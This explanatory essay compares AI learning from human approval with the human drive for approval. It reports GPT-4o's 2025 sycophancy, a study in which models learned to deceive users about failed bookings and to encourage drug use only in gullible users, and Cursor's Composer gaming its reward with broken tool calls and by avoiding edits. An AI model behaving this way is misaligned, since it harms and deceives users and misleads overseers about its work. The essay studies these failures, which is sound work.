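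Anyone could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. It also treated as weaker signals the gestures that users already made to one another, such as hugs and spanks. Users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them, so at least some of their approval was not an attempt to teach it.

Cobot credited each signal to its latest unprompted action, and its learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. This handled delay more crudely than TAMER's method. If a user asked Cobot a question and rewarded a good answer, the reward went to Cobot's last unprompted action instead. Isbell and colleagues accepted such mistakes as noise.

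Over five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, so users rewarded or punished at most about one action in twenty. Of these users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer and only 15 gave 50 or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, supplied 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

Isbell and colleagues had expected a few enthusiasts to dominate, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of those present. For most users, the policy stayed close to random because they gave too little feedback or had no strong preferences. Cobot learned to choose a roll call with probability 0.99 for User M (0.22 by chance) and to remark on the mood of the room with probability 0.38 for User S (0.11 by chance). When either user entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards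 what that person had rewarded, then back when they left.

A few users' preferences depended on the circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated itself. MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers also judged a step by what the dog had done before, but Cobot could take account of this because its state included whether it had already used the same roll call. A designer can sometimes deal with policy-dependent feedback by including the agent's own recent behaviour in the state.

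Cobot's average reward fell as it learned, and Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. First, users valued novelty, so a joke that they rewarded in May could annoy them by September. Second, once Cobot behaved as users wished, they no longer bothered to reward it or to punish an occasional mistake. Isbell and colleagues support the second reason with Users M and S, who gave less feedback over time although Cobot's policies for them matched their preferences.

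Cobot's policies matched the rewards M and S had given, but this doesn't prove that they still enjoyed the result. They would also have stopped typing commands at Cobot if they had grown bored of its chatter. Still, the drop in rewards fits the laboratory finding that praise fades as a learner improves, and it lasted for months among people who could ignore the learner whenever they liked. A count of rewards also can't measure success, since both satisfied and bored users stop giving them.

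### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

At worst, Cobot annoyed its users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind it, and many users found that it had begun to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, though a model could also learn to flatter without aiming for approval.

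According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained straight away. One user pitched a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, as a joke, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users, as Fortune reported.

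OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight of each signal helps determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher training data. In its "early assessment", OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination might have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

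This could happen through several small changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 1. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the frank answer earns 0.85 and the flattering one 0.79. At 40%, the frank answer earns 0.80 and the flattering one 0.82, so training now favours flattery. The two answers earn the same reward at 37.5%. Several adjustments of a few points each could together move the weight past that threshold, even though testing any one of them alone would reveal no problem.

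*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a firmer account. It reports that teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that "the culprit" was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's own text says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the change. Neither account describes what happened when engineers removed only the thumbs signal, which would show whether that signal was responsible.

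User approval also affected the update in a second way. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and gave them to small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it felt wrong because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Choosing the version that users liked best could have favoured a flattering one even if the thumbs data had played no part in training.

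The problem began before HH. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI says that the new thumbs signal arrived with the April update, so it cannot explain GG's sycophancy. However, the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models, so earlier versions may have learned from the same buttons in some other way.

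In the first statement, OpenAI also says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That focus could explain why users who tried HH liked it, while many complained about it after its release. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and one compliment is pleasant, but someone who has received twenty, or has seen the chatbot compliment everybody, may value them less. However, the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have wanted something different from the quieter majority.

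Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the thumbs signal, or even to the April update, because OpenAI withdrew HH within days and kept GG as the default for months. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, but troubled people may also turn to it more.

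In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that a December memo from Altman asked for "better use of user signals", and interprets this as relying more on user feedback, even if that meant more sycophancy. The quoted phrase could refer to training models on those signals or to using them to choose between models.

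### A controlled test with simulated users

Five months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model learns only from user feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as good and the worst-rated as bad, and trained the model on them. They then repeated the cycle with the new version.

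They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad rating for each conversation rather than paired comparisons, so it can use feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

The conversations covered four kinds of use and had 128,000 different openings in total. In one, the user confides in the chatbot as if it were a therapist and wants to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. In another, the user asks it to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. In the other two, users ask whether to try something risky for the first time, or raise political questions that reveal their own opinions.

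In the first experiments, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful methods could win the user's approval. The model became harmful within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug users, left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking failed, it claimed success or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

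Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Each conversation opened with background on the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others sensible advice.

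A model trained on user approval can learn to encourage drug use only with users whose background suggests that they will like it. Encouraging drug use in every conversation would win approval from 2% of users and lose it from 98%, so training would suppress it. Targeted encouragement wins approval from the 2% without losing it from the others. The effect also appeared when the background didn't describe these users as gullible.

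Cobot did something similar when it played roll calls for User M and returned to its usual mixture after M left. Its designers built in a separate policy for each person, whereas Williams and colleagues' model learned to distinguish users by the text it read. In both cases, approval from a few people produced behaviour that other users never saw. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a certain cue. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

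Remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved. On published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users also scored about the same as the original.

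A second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

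The therapy and political conversations had only one exchange, so the harm didn't depend on the model planning for a later reward. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not make the models noticeably worse. TAMER's agent can be myopic because its trainer thinks ahead, but the simulated users didn't. They rewarded a false claim about a booking because they couldn't see the error, and they rewarded encouragement because its harm would come later.

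Williams and colleagues also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and seldom gave an openly harmful motive. This is weak evidence about whether the model wanted approval, because its written reasoning may not match whatever produced the reply. The result is also equally consistent with a model that was trying to be liked and one that had learned a way of treating certain people and a justification for it.

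The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers simulated the users and made some of them favor harmful answers, so we can't tell from the results how many real people do. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't fill the gap, since a person in such a state might not reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent user study by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training led models to mislead human judges on factual and coding questions.

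### Code editors that learn from their users

Later cases involve real users, though not in therapy. Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor turns these choices into reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

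$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Comparisons between suggestions would not set this threshold, because they don't show whether a suggestion is better than none.

Cursor uses this reward in the same kind of update as COACH. The system handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, releasing a new version to users and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

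By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, with rewards based on users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In tests against other versions, users kept 2.28% more of the improved version's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

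Composer also found ways to avoid penalties. The training system originally discarded any example with an incorrect tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

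Both tricks exploited a gap in the feedback. An agent that expects a punishment does better with an outcome that earns no score. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of 0 for making no suggestion, because a bad suggestion is worse than none. Composer avoided punishment by finding outcomes that Cursor had unintentionally left unscored.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating riskier for the model as well as more tempting, because people who are trying to get work done notice when it fails them, so each attempt "becomes a bug report". They add that the reward has to capture what users truly want. The argument is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but much weaker for flattery. The users who tried HH in April 2025 liked it, and their reactions counted in favour of its release.

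A Tab press is also a poor measure of approval, because it shows only that the programmer wants that piece of code. A thumbs-up is closer to praise, and a hug for Cobot is closer still. The signals that companies can collect most easily, such as accepted edits and return visits, are mostly like the Tab press.

### From immediate to logged reward

These systems differ in how long a user's reaction takes to change them. The table orders them by this delay and also includes RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a published imitation of Cursor's method.

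| System | Signal | Delay before it changes the system |
|---|---|---|
| RLinf's code assistant | Whether the user presses Tab within ten seconds | Designed to be immediate |
| Cobot | Commands, hugs and spanks | Minutes |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Reactions to edits and replies | About five hours |
| Williams and colleagues' models | Simulated ratings | One round of training |
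| GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Until a later update, probably weeks or months |

The last entry is an estimate. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before May 2025, and the company doesn't say how old the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data were.

Even the fastest system needs a rule for handling silence from users. RLinf counts ten seconds without a key press as a rejection, even if the programmer is still reading the suggestion. Cobot's users mostly stayed silent, and it did not count silence against an action.

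The length of the delay matters less than whether the system has changed in the meantime. Jain explains that the update rule is only valid for actions taken by the current version of the model, which is why Cursor replaces its data quickly. A delay of five hours may be short enough if users are reacting to the version that will be trained on their feedback. A thumbs-up for an old version of GPT-4o may be weak evidence about the new one.

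If users judge a chatbot as people judged MacGlashan and colleagues' dog, by whether its behavior is improving, the delay between their feedback and training could itself produce sycophancy. A user who finds the chatbot rather cold gives a warm reply a thumbs-up because it is an improvement. By the time OpenAI trains on that reaction, the chatbot may already be warmer, and training makes it warmer still. If the delay were only minutes, the user could stop praising warmth once the chatbot was warm enough. None of the published accounts includes a test of this explanation.

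The user who gives the feedback also sees less of its effect as the delay grows. User M could watch Cobot come to favor roll calls, and Isbell and colleagues had wanted fast learning because they feared that people would stop training an agent that didn't respond. A Tab user affects a model that hundreds of millions of other requests are also changing. Someone who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up in the spring of 2025 could not see what it had taught the model. When the model became too flattering, public complaints and a decision by OpenAI's staff reversed the change.

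## Evidence that approval is a reward for humans

OpenAI made the thumbs-up part of ChatGPT's reward by choosing to train on it. Nobody chooses what rewards a person, so researchers have to infer it from how people's brains respond and how their behaviour changes. Some have scanned people's brains as they learned that others thought well of them, and others have studied how likes affect what people post online and how often. This work is good evidence that approval acts as a reward for adults, but much weaker evidence that people are born that way. By the time people take part in these studies, approval has been bringing them other good things for years, so they may have learned to value it.

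### Praise and money in the scanner

Most brain studies of approval use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood as an indirect sign of neural activity in each small region. They concentrate on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards such as food and money. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned 19 people in experiments that used money and a good reputation as rewards. Gaining a good reputation strongly activated areas of the striatum that overlapped with those activated by money. The researchers took this as support for a "common neural currency", a single scale on which the brain values different kinds of reward. In *For Love or Money* (2008), Saxe and Haushofer discussed this experiment and one by Zink and colleagues from the same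 issue of *Neuron*, and concluded that the striatum carries a common signal for money, praise and status.

*Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* shows more concretely how gains in reputation can be studied in a scanner. Participants played a card game for money and, in a separate task, saw words that they believed someone had used to describe them. Afterwards they rated how desirable each word was, so the researchers could compare high praise with faint praise just as they compared large wins with small ones. The nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral (lower) striatum. Its response to gains in a person's own reputation, relative to gains for others, predicted that person's social media use. The direction of causation is unclear, since years of collecting likes could have strengthened the response.

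Other teams have found the overlap too, which matters because nineteen people is a small sample. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a study of people with psychosis, found that social and monetary incentives engaged an overlapping network that included the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain, as they had in healthy people. The review *Seven computations of the social brain* describes a game in which one player advised another. Activity in the adviser's ventral striatum rose when the other player took the advice and when the advice led that player to win money.

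The overlap is only partial, though. The same review describes an experiment in which anticipating either money or social reward activated the ventral striatum, but receiving money went with more activity in the thalamus and receiving social reward with more in the amygdala. In *Your smile won't affect me*, the ventral striatum responded to the prospect of seeing a happy face but not a wallet with coins in it. That result is fragile because the active clusters contained only two or three voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. Participants also rated the faces as more rewarding than the wallets, so a picture of a wallet may have been a poor substitute for money.

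Overlapping activity in the striatum does not show that the same neurons respond to praise and money, because each voxel contains a great many neurons. One group could respond to praise and a neighbouring group to money, and the scan would look the same as if a single group responded to both. The National Institute for Physiological Sciences (2008) therefore went too far when it stated, in a press release on Izuma, Saito and Sadato's experiment, that the results "strongly suggest" that the striatum processes social reward like monetary reward.

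People also differ in how strongly they respond. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* reports that people who particularly enjoy reciprocal relationships showed stronger striatal activity when they anticipated a social reward. In *Increased frequency of social interaction is associated with enjoyment enhancement*, 38 young adults played a ball-tossing game, and receiving the ball more often increased activity in the right ventral striatum. The increase was clearest in people who don't usually look forward to social rewards. The two results are consistent if the brain measures a reward against what the person expected, because someone who expects little from other people is more surprised to be thrown the ball. However, being thrown the ball is a sign of inclusion, which is less than approval.

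### Praise as a predictor of reward

A response in the striatum doesn't show whether people want approval as an end or as a means. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, a study of people with a rare genetic condition, notes that dopamine neurons in the striatum signal prediction errors, the difference between the outcome a person expected and the one she got. Reinforcement learning usually defines the prediction error as

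$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived and *V* gives the values of the states before it (*s*) and after it (*s*′).

Suppose a colleague praises a woman who expected nothing, so *V*(*s*) is 0. If praise is rewarding in itself, with *r* at 1 and no further benefit expected, the prediction error is 1. If praise is only a means to other rewards, *r* is 0, but she is now in a state that tends to lead to help, friendship or promotion. If that state is worth 1 after discounting, the prediction error is again 1, and the scanner would record the same response in both cases.

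The striatum responds to money, even though people have to learn its value. One would therefore expect striatal responses to approval and money to overlap whether approval is a learned reward, like money, or an innate one, like food.

Learning experiments have the same problem. Sailer, Wurm and Pfabigan (2023), in *Social and non-social feedback stimuli lead to comparable levels of reward learning*, used an online task in which rewards arrived only some of the time, and found that people learned about as well from social feedback as from other kinds. This is good evidence that approval can teach as a reward does, but people would also learn from a smile that had merely come to predict good things.

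### Likes and the timing of posts

Laboratory experiments give people rewards for about an hour, whereas social media users collect approval for years. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They drew on a finding from animal research that a rat free to press a lever at any time presses more often when food has been arriving at a higher rate, because it misses more food with each idle minute. If likes are rewards, people should likewise post again sooner when likes have been plentiful.

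Lindström and colleagues' model treats each post as a decision about how long to wait, τ. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and that cost falls as the wait gets longer. Waiting also means missing out on likes, and that cost rises with the wait and with the average rate of reward, written R̄. The simplest costs with these properties are *C*/τ for effort, where *C* is how much the person minds making it, and R̄τ for the missed likes. Their sum is smallest at

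$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\bar{R}}}$$

In this simple version, the best wait halves if the rate of reward rises fourfold, and shortens by about 0.5% if the rate rises by 1%. On Instagram, a 1% rise in the model's estimate of the rate of reward went with a wait 0.34% shorter, or about five minutes. On the forums, the wait was between 0.18% and 0.41% shorter. People's responses therefore went in the predicted direction but were smaller than predicted.

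For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which people post at their own steady rate regardless of likes. When their rate of reward was high, they waited about 18% less between posts, or roughly eight hours. Some people make money from being popular on Instagram, but there is little prospect of that on a gardening forum, and the gardeners also waited about 18% less. Money therefore doesn't explain the effect, although gardeners may value likes for other things they bring, such as advice or company.

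Some people hardly responded to likes. Lindström and colleagues sorted users into four groups by how they learned. One group had low learning rates, and the steady-rate model fitted it much better. On Instagram, people with more followers also seemed to get less out of each additional like.

These data don't rule out other causes. For example, a gardener has more to photograph in June, and her photographs may also get more likes then, so she could post faster without caring about likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes (joke images with captions) as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. Other users appeared to respond, but the researchers controlled the number of likes, giving 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes.

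The experiment by Lindström and colleagues is some of the best evidence that people will work for approval that brings nothing else, since the likes came from strangers and the session lasted only 25 minutes. It isn't conclusive, because participants may have already learned to value likes on ordinary social media, and habits rarely fade that quickly. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that people also post to express themselves and build relationships, and that behavioural data can't identify the brain mechanism.

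### Likes and moral outrage

Likes may also change what people write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied this with 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They had people label 26,000 tweets by whether they expressed moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program on these labels to measure how much outrage each user expressed from day to day.

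Brady and colleagues found that when a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. They adjusted for how much the user tweeted and for the feedback on the user's other tweets, so the result doesn't just reflect popular people tweeting more. They point out that small effects can accumulate over time and across a network. But they also found a smaller effect among people who had been tweeting longer, as one would expect if most of the learning happens early.

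Unexpectedly high feedback, meaning more than a user had averaged over the previous week, also predicted more outrage the next day. Less feedback than usual had no consistent effect across the two groups of users that Brady and colleagues studied. They suggest that this is because platforms make likes conspicuous and a lack of them easy to overlook. An artificial agent has a similar problem when its trainer stops giving feedback.

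Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, in which either most tweets expressed outrage or none did. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and received likes after each choice. In both experiments, people increasingly chose the kind of tweet that earned more likes. However, the researchers had given them an incentive to maximise likes, so the results show that people can learn from likes when likes are the goal, but not that likes are rewarding in themselves. Lindström and colleagues' experiment is the better test of that because its participants posted as often as they wished.

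Even together, these studies don't show every step between reward processing in the brain and behavior on social media. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, which proposes a neural theory of status, treats the mechanism that would link online outrage to reward processing as hypothetical.

### Praise as information

People could post more after receiving likes without finding the likes rewarding. Someone whose memes get 15 likes each could reasonably conclude that her audience enjoys them, and post more because she wants to entertain. Ho and colleagues drew the same distinction with the example of Eve, whose sticker could be a treat or a sign that she had done the right thing.

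Brady and colleagues' experiments show that people learn what others want without being rewarded for it. People who had scrolled through an outraged feed usually chose an outraged tweet first, before they had received any likes. They also learned less from later likes than people who had seen a neutral feed, perhaps because they already knew most of what the likes showed. But this doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because someone who wanted likes for their own sake would also use the feed to find out how to get them, and would then have less left to learn.

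The accounts predict different behaviour once praise stops. A learner who wants only the praise should gradually give up the behaviour, while one who took the praise as evidence has no reason to change, since the end of praise doesn't make the earlier evidence wrong. Parents seem to rely on this when they stop praising a child for using the toilet and expect the habit to last. The habit might also last for other reasons, such as the comfort of dry clothes.

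Who gives the praise should matter whether people want approval for its own sake or use it as evidence of how well they are doing, which makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. A piano teacher's approval is better evidence of good playing than a neighbour's, so a pupil who wants to play well will listen more to the teacher. A pupil who only wants to be admired may do the same because she looks up to the teacher. Most people probably both want approval and learn from it, since anyone who wants approval has a reason to study what earns it.

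### Byrnes's Approval Reward

The brain studies and the social media studies measure responses to approval but don't explain in detail where a drive for it would come from. Byrnes proposed an explanation in 2025. He assumes that the brain has an innate reward function that makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and dozens of other things good or bad. He suggests that part of this function is a circuit of neuron groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep brain regions that also help control hunger, and that this circuit responds to what a person believes other people are feeling.

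If a person believes that a friend is suffering, the circuit makes her feel bad. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward, using "reward" as AI researchers do, so it can be negative. If she believes that the friend has feelings about her or something she is doing, the circuit produces Approval Reward, which is pleasant when those feelings are good and unpleasant when they are bad. The circuit works differently for enemies, and can make their suffering pleasant to her.

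How rewarding a person finds approval depends on where the other person stands on a scale from friend to enemy, and on how much the encounter arouses her physically. This arousal tracks how important the encounter seems to her. Byrnes thinks that arousal multiplies the reward, so approval from someone she loves or admires is very rewarding, while approval from someone she finds unimportant is barely rewarding. He uses this to explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

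The reward depends on a person's belief about how someone else feels, even if that belief is wrong. Byrnes illustrates this with an invented conversation, modelled on an eight-year-old he knows, in which a boy begs Byrnes to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes watches, says he still doesn't care, and walks off, but the boy thanks him and beams. Byrnes's explanation is that the boy loves beating the boss, so he wrongly assumes that anyone who sees it will feel the same.

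Byrnes believes that imagining an admired person's reaction also triggers the reward, though more weakly than the real reaction does. He guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without realising it, and that the result is what we call pride. For example, a man feels good in baggy jeans because he half-imagines being seen by friends who like them. Byrnes noticed that when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he gets an urge to reread it. He now thinks that he imagines the other person enjoying each paragraph as he rereads.

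Byrnes also uses this to explain why people follow norms when nobody will find out. Alice may be sure that Bob will never learn what she did, but the situation resembles earlier ones in which someone caught her, and that is enough to make the thought unpleasant. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which is frightening even if you know the spider can't get out. He expects the effect to be small in some cases, and people to break norms more often when they are confident they won't be caught.

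An ordinary learner would also come to feel something when it imagined praise, because it would have learned to expect praise to follow. But that expectation should fade if no praise ever came. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that the generalisation happens inside the reward function itself, so imagining praise produces real reward. That would explain how a person's pride can last for years when nobody is watching. His evidence is mostly introspection and everyday observation, which suggest the idea but don't test it.

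The fMRI studies also don't test whether the reward comes from Byrnes's circuit or from years of experience. They look mainly at the striatum, which would respond to approval in either case. Finding the circuit would be better evidence, but Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, the neuron groups that would represent friend and enemy are "not yet known to science". He suspects they are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied.

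### Is the drive innate?

People could learn to want approval because it helps them get other things. The review *The role of the striatum in social behavior* gives an example from research on cooperation. Someone who helps a stranger in public may later receive help from a person who saw it. If this happens often enough, a good reputation becomes valuable for the help it brings, and people can start seeking one without an innate drive to do so.

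The same example also suggests why a drive for approval might have evolved. Ancestors who cared about their reputation would have received more help, whether or not they knew why they cared, just as people who enjoy sugar get energy without thinking about calories. Both views are compatible with approval being useful, but they differ over whether each person has to discover that it is.

It is hard to tell whether children's drive for approval is innate or learned. From the first weeks of life, a baby's parents smile at her while they feed and comfort her, so by the time she is old enough to work for praise, she has had thousands of chances to learn that smiling people bring good things. Lindström and colleagues note that adolescents tend to be more sensitive than adults to social rewards and punishments. That could reflect a maturing drive, or it could be because friends and popularity matter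 a great deal at school.

Differences between people provide some indirect evidence. People with Williams syndrome, who are missing a small set of genes, are often unusually sociable, and *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* reports that feedback from people helps them learn. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* describes an experiment in which a good reputation increased striatal activity in most people but not in people with autism, which has a large genetic component. Both findings suggest that genes affect how rewarding approval is. But genes may act indirectly, for instance by affecting how much a child looks at faces and therefore learns from them. Delmonte, Balsters and colleagues (2012) also pointed out in *Social and monetary reward processing in autism spectrum disorders* that it was unresolved whether autistic people respond differently to social rewards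 in particular or to rewards in general.

Upbringing seems to matter as well. *Your smile won't affect me* found an association between how hostile mothers were to their children and how those children's brains responded to reward as adults. An approval drive could still be innate if experience strengthened or weakened it, as experience changes people's tastes in food. The association could also be partly genetic, since mothers pass on genes to their children.

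Byrnes prefers innate explanations of personality because twin and family studies find that much of the difference between adults from the same culture is heritable. This supports the idea that people's drives differ in strength for genetic reasons. It doesn't show that approval is one of those drives, because heritability measures how much genes explain the differences between people. A drive equally strong in everyone would have zero heritability, and a heritable difference in concern for approval could come from shyness or anxiety. Byrnes also points out that genes may work through experience, for example by making some people more likely to be humiliated at school.

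### One mechanism or several

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain many things, including seeking credit, avoiding blame, wanting status, following norms and punishing people who break them. He finds it elegant that one circuit could be behind them all, but adds that nobody should have expected this in advance, and that two, three or seven circuits could have had the same effects.

Even within Byrnes's account, it is hard to tell what people want. When a man brings a friend good news, Byrnes's view is that the friend's happiness with him is rewarding in itself and any gain in status is a bonus. On a rival view, the man wants the status, and the friend's happiness is a way of getting it. Byrnes thinks his view is right but accepts that both predict more or less the same behaviour, so behavioural studies, such as those of social media, are unlikely to show which is correct.

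Punishment is harder to explain by a desire for approval. One reader objected that punishing people for breaking norms could never start, because nobody would expect approval for it if nobody had done it before. Byrnes replied that it could begin with ordinary conflict. If a girl wants pizza and her sister keeps arguing for sushi, the girl may get angry and start to treat her sister as an enemy. Other people then learn that anger at someone means disapproval of what that person is doing. After that, a person can show her friends that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. This reply is plausible, but it relies on anger at least as much as on approval.

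Researchers could test one prediction of the theory without finding the neurons. If arousal multiplies everything the circuit does, people with unusually low arousal should care less about approval and about other people's suffering, but want food as much as anyone. Byrnes thinks this describes many people who are called sociopaths. Someone who cared a great deal about approval and very little about other people's suffering would be a counterexample, and one reader described themselves to him in almost those terms. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel sympathy without noticing it, or might have found it so painful that they learned early on to avoid feeling it. Either could be true, but if hidden sympathy can explain every such case, the prediction no longer tests the theory.

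## Theoretical arguments over whether live reward models an approval drive

If Byrnes is right, a circuit in the human brain turns beliefs about other people's feelings into reward. Machine learners have no such circuit, so a trainer's button press or a reward model's score has to stand in for it. Theorists disagree about which of these is closer to the human drive. They also disagree about whether an agent that learns from approval ends up wanting approval. If it doesn't, we may not learn much about people from the comparison.

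### The case for live reward

When a girl shows her father a drawing, he responds while she is still holding it, and he takes into account that last month she couldn't draw a face. If she wants more praise, she can fetch another drawing. A person giving live reward can also respond to a particular act right away and take the agent's progress into account, and the agent can act to seek more reward. Preference training has few of these features.

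Live reward comes from a particular person. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, so User M's rewards shaped what it did when M was in the room and had little effect when M was away. A reward model usually combines many annotators' choices into one score that doesn't represent any one person's opinion.

Live reward can also continue for as long as the agent acts. A chatbot adapts to its user within a conversation, but its policy stays fixed between rounds of training. Live reward can also reflect the learner's progress, because trainers judge an action against what the agent did before. A reward model gives a passable poem the same score whether it is the chatbot's best so far or its worst.

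The most persuasive similarity is that a learner can seek out live reward. The virtual dog moved slowly when it was unsure, which let its trainers give clearer guidance, and people trained Li and colleagues' agents for longer when they could see how well the agents were doing. The designers had built in these behaviours, so neither agent was trying to attract attention. But an agent that looked further ahead could learn to attract it, since attention brings reward. In that respect it would resemble the boy who begged Byrnes to watch him beat the boss. A chatbot trained with a reward model can learn to write text that scores well, but it can't get more attention from the reward model.

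### Judging the recipe or the cake

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human text and preferences can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, over months or years. This is a prominent recent argument for learning from live signals, but it isn't about modelling people.

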